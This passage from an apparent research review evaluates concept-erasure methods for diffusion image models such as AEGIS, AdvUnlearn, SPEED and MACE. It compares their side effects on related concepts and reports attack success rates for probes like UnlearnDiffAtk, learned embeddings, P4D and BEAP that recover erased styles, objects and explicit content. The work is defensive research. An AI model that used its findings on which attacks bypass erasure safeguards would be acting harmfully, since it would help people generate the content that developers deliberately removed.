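AEGIS has the best results in this table, but the comparison uses the weaker version of AdvUnlearn so that every method edits the U-Net. In the AdvUnlearn paper, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against the text-encoder version was 2% for Van Gogh and 6% for churches, which is better than AEGIS for Van Gogh and level with it for churches. STEREO's 30% attack success rate for Van Gogh also contrasts with the 0% that Xiang and colleagues measured with the same attack.

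AEGIS was less robust on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder and training data from version 1.4. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate rose from 12% to 28% for Van Gogh and from 6% to 16% for churches, so robustness on version 1.4 may not carry over to another base model.

### The cost to other images

Robustness does not always come with a large loss of general quality. In the *SPEED* comparison, AdvUnlearn changed ordinary images more than any other method, but hardened SPEED changed them only slightly more than plain SPEED did. After erasing explicit content, AEGIS had a slightly better FID than ESD (17.4 against 18.2).

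However, a model can keep its general image quality and still do worse on concepts close to the erased one. Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style and measured how much pictures in the styles of Picasso, Monet, Gauguin and Caravaggio changed. The average FID between the old and new pictures was 29 for SPEED, 44 for UCE, 104 for ESD-x, 111 for R.A.C.E. and 152 for Receler. R.A.C.E. and Receler, two of the most heavily affected models, were hardened, but ESD-u, which has no adversarial training, scored 137, so hardening is not the only cause. SPEED's low figure comes from its plain version, which UnlearnDiffAtk defeated 75% of the time on explicit content. It is unknown whether the hardened version changes other painters' styles as little.

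A test can easily miss this kind of damage. When Chavhan and colleagues used ConceptPrune to erase the English springer, the breed disappeared completely, and a classifier still recognised the nine other test classes 93.7% of the time. They also noticed that a few related breeds had disappeared, which the score did not reflect because none of the other classes is a dog. ConceptACP has a similar problem with explicit content, sometimes removing the whole person from the picture.

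Erasing many concepts at once makes the damage worse. After UCE erased 100 celebrities, a detector recognised 100 other celebrities in only 20.9% of their pictures, down from 89.7%. MACE kept the rate at 80.2% and SPEED at 85.5%.

Varied training prompts can sometimes improve both erasure and preservation. When Pham and colleagues erased ten celebrities with AP, varied prompts lowered the erased faces' resemblance score from 13.6 to 6.1 and raised the score for other celebrities from 15.0 to 51.2. Some of AP's damage therefore came from training on bare names. With UCE, however, their variant erased slightly better but lowered the score for other celebrities from 31.4 to 24.4.

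### Probes that the developer did not train against

Adversarial training protects a model from the inputs found by the attack used during training. Zhang and colleagues tested how far this protection extended to other searches by attacking the finished AdvUnlearn models with UnlearnDiffAtk, Concept Inversion's learned embeddings, and PEZ, the token search that Hsu and colleagues had also tried in Ring-A-Bell.

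| Target concept | PEZ | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Church | 2 | 6 | 36 |
| Parachute | 0 | 14 | 48 |
| Tench | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 8 | 44 |

AdvUnlearn protected well against attacks that use real tokens but much less well against learned embeddings, even though the attack used in its training also adjusts an embedding. That attack changes one vector in front of the concept's name, whereas Concept Inversion replaces the name and learns from pictures of the target.

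Zhang and colleagues reply that textual inversion can represent objects a model never saw in training, so some of these recoveries may come from the embedding. The earlier experiments with missing digits support this only in part. The objection applies less to AdvUnlearn, which leaves the U-Net unchanged. The U-Net can still draw a church as well as before if it receives the right text vectors, so AdvUnlearn has blocked routes to the concept without removing the ability to draw it. TINA+ later bypassed AdvUnlearn using only the starting noise.

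A hardened model can still be vulnerable to attacks similar to the one used in its training. P4D uses guidance from the original model, much as AEGIS's training attack does, yet it recovered Van Gogh's style from AEGIS 36% of the time. One likely reason is that AEGIS takes a single attack step per update to save time, while a tester can run a long search on the finished model.

The methods in this section have faced very different tests:

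- Diversified Unlearning's main robustness tests used prepared prompts and added noise, with no search on the erased model.
- ConceptACP faced prompt sets and prompts transferred from another model.
- ConceptPrune, SPEED and AEGIS faced white-box searches in their own papers, but those searches already existed when the methods appeared.
- AdvUnlearn, MACE and Receler have also faced later probes by other researchers.

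The last group gives the best evidence about unknown probes. MACE and Receler let through at most 7% of the prepared prompts in the *SPEED* tests, but BEAP, which needs only images from the model, later recovered explicit content almost every time from models erased with either method. Newer methods that score well on prepared prompts may do no better against such probes.

A developer could get some warning that a model's protection is narrow by keeping one kind of probe out of the design process. For example, the developer could harden the model against token and embedding searches, fix every setting, and only then see whether it fails when tested with rewritten prompts and starting noise.

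### Erasure as one layer of defence

Defenders can reply that erasure can be useful without stopping every attacker. For released models, Xiahou and colleagues aim only to make an attacker alter the weights rather than just detach a safeguard. Chavhan and colleagues make a similar case for pruning. By this standard, edits built into the U-Net have an advantage over added modules and replacement text encoders, although the white-box results show that an attacker may not need to alter the weights.

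Erasure can be useful in a hosted service even when a persistent search would eventually defeat it, because the service can combine it with filters. Suppose the original model draws the target for 80% of an attacker's prompts and an output filter misses 10% of those pictures. Then 8% of tries succeed, and the attacker needs 12.5 tries on average. If erasure lowers the 80% to 5%, only 0.5% of tries succeed and the attacker needs 200 on average, which gives the service more chances to notice the attacker and block the account.

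The calculation assumes the filter works equally well on both models, but detectors can miss more of an erased model's degraded pictures. An attacker can also reuse prompts that work, so later pictures may take far fewer than 200 tries.

When weights are released, how much erasure hinders an attacker depends on what else is available. Someone who wants pictures of springers has little reason to attack an erased copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 while the original is free to download. Erasure is a greater obstacle when the developer applies it before the first release and keeps the original private. Attackers then also lack the surrogate they would need for Han and colleagues' search.

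Layers of protection can also interfere with each other. If erasure has made the model ignore the concept's name, a negative prompt with that name has little effect, even when other inputs still produce the concept. Probing each layer separately may overstate how much protection the combination gives, so a developer who plans to use both should probe them together.
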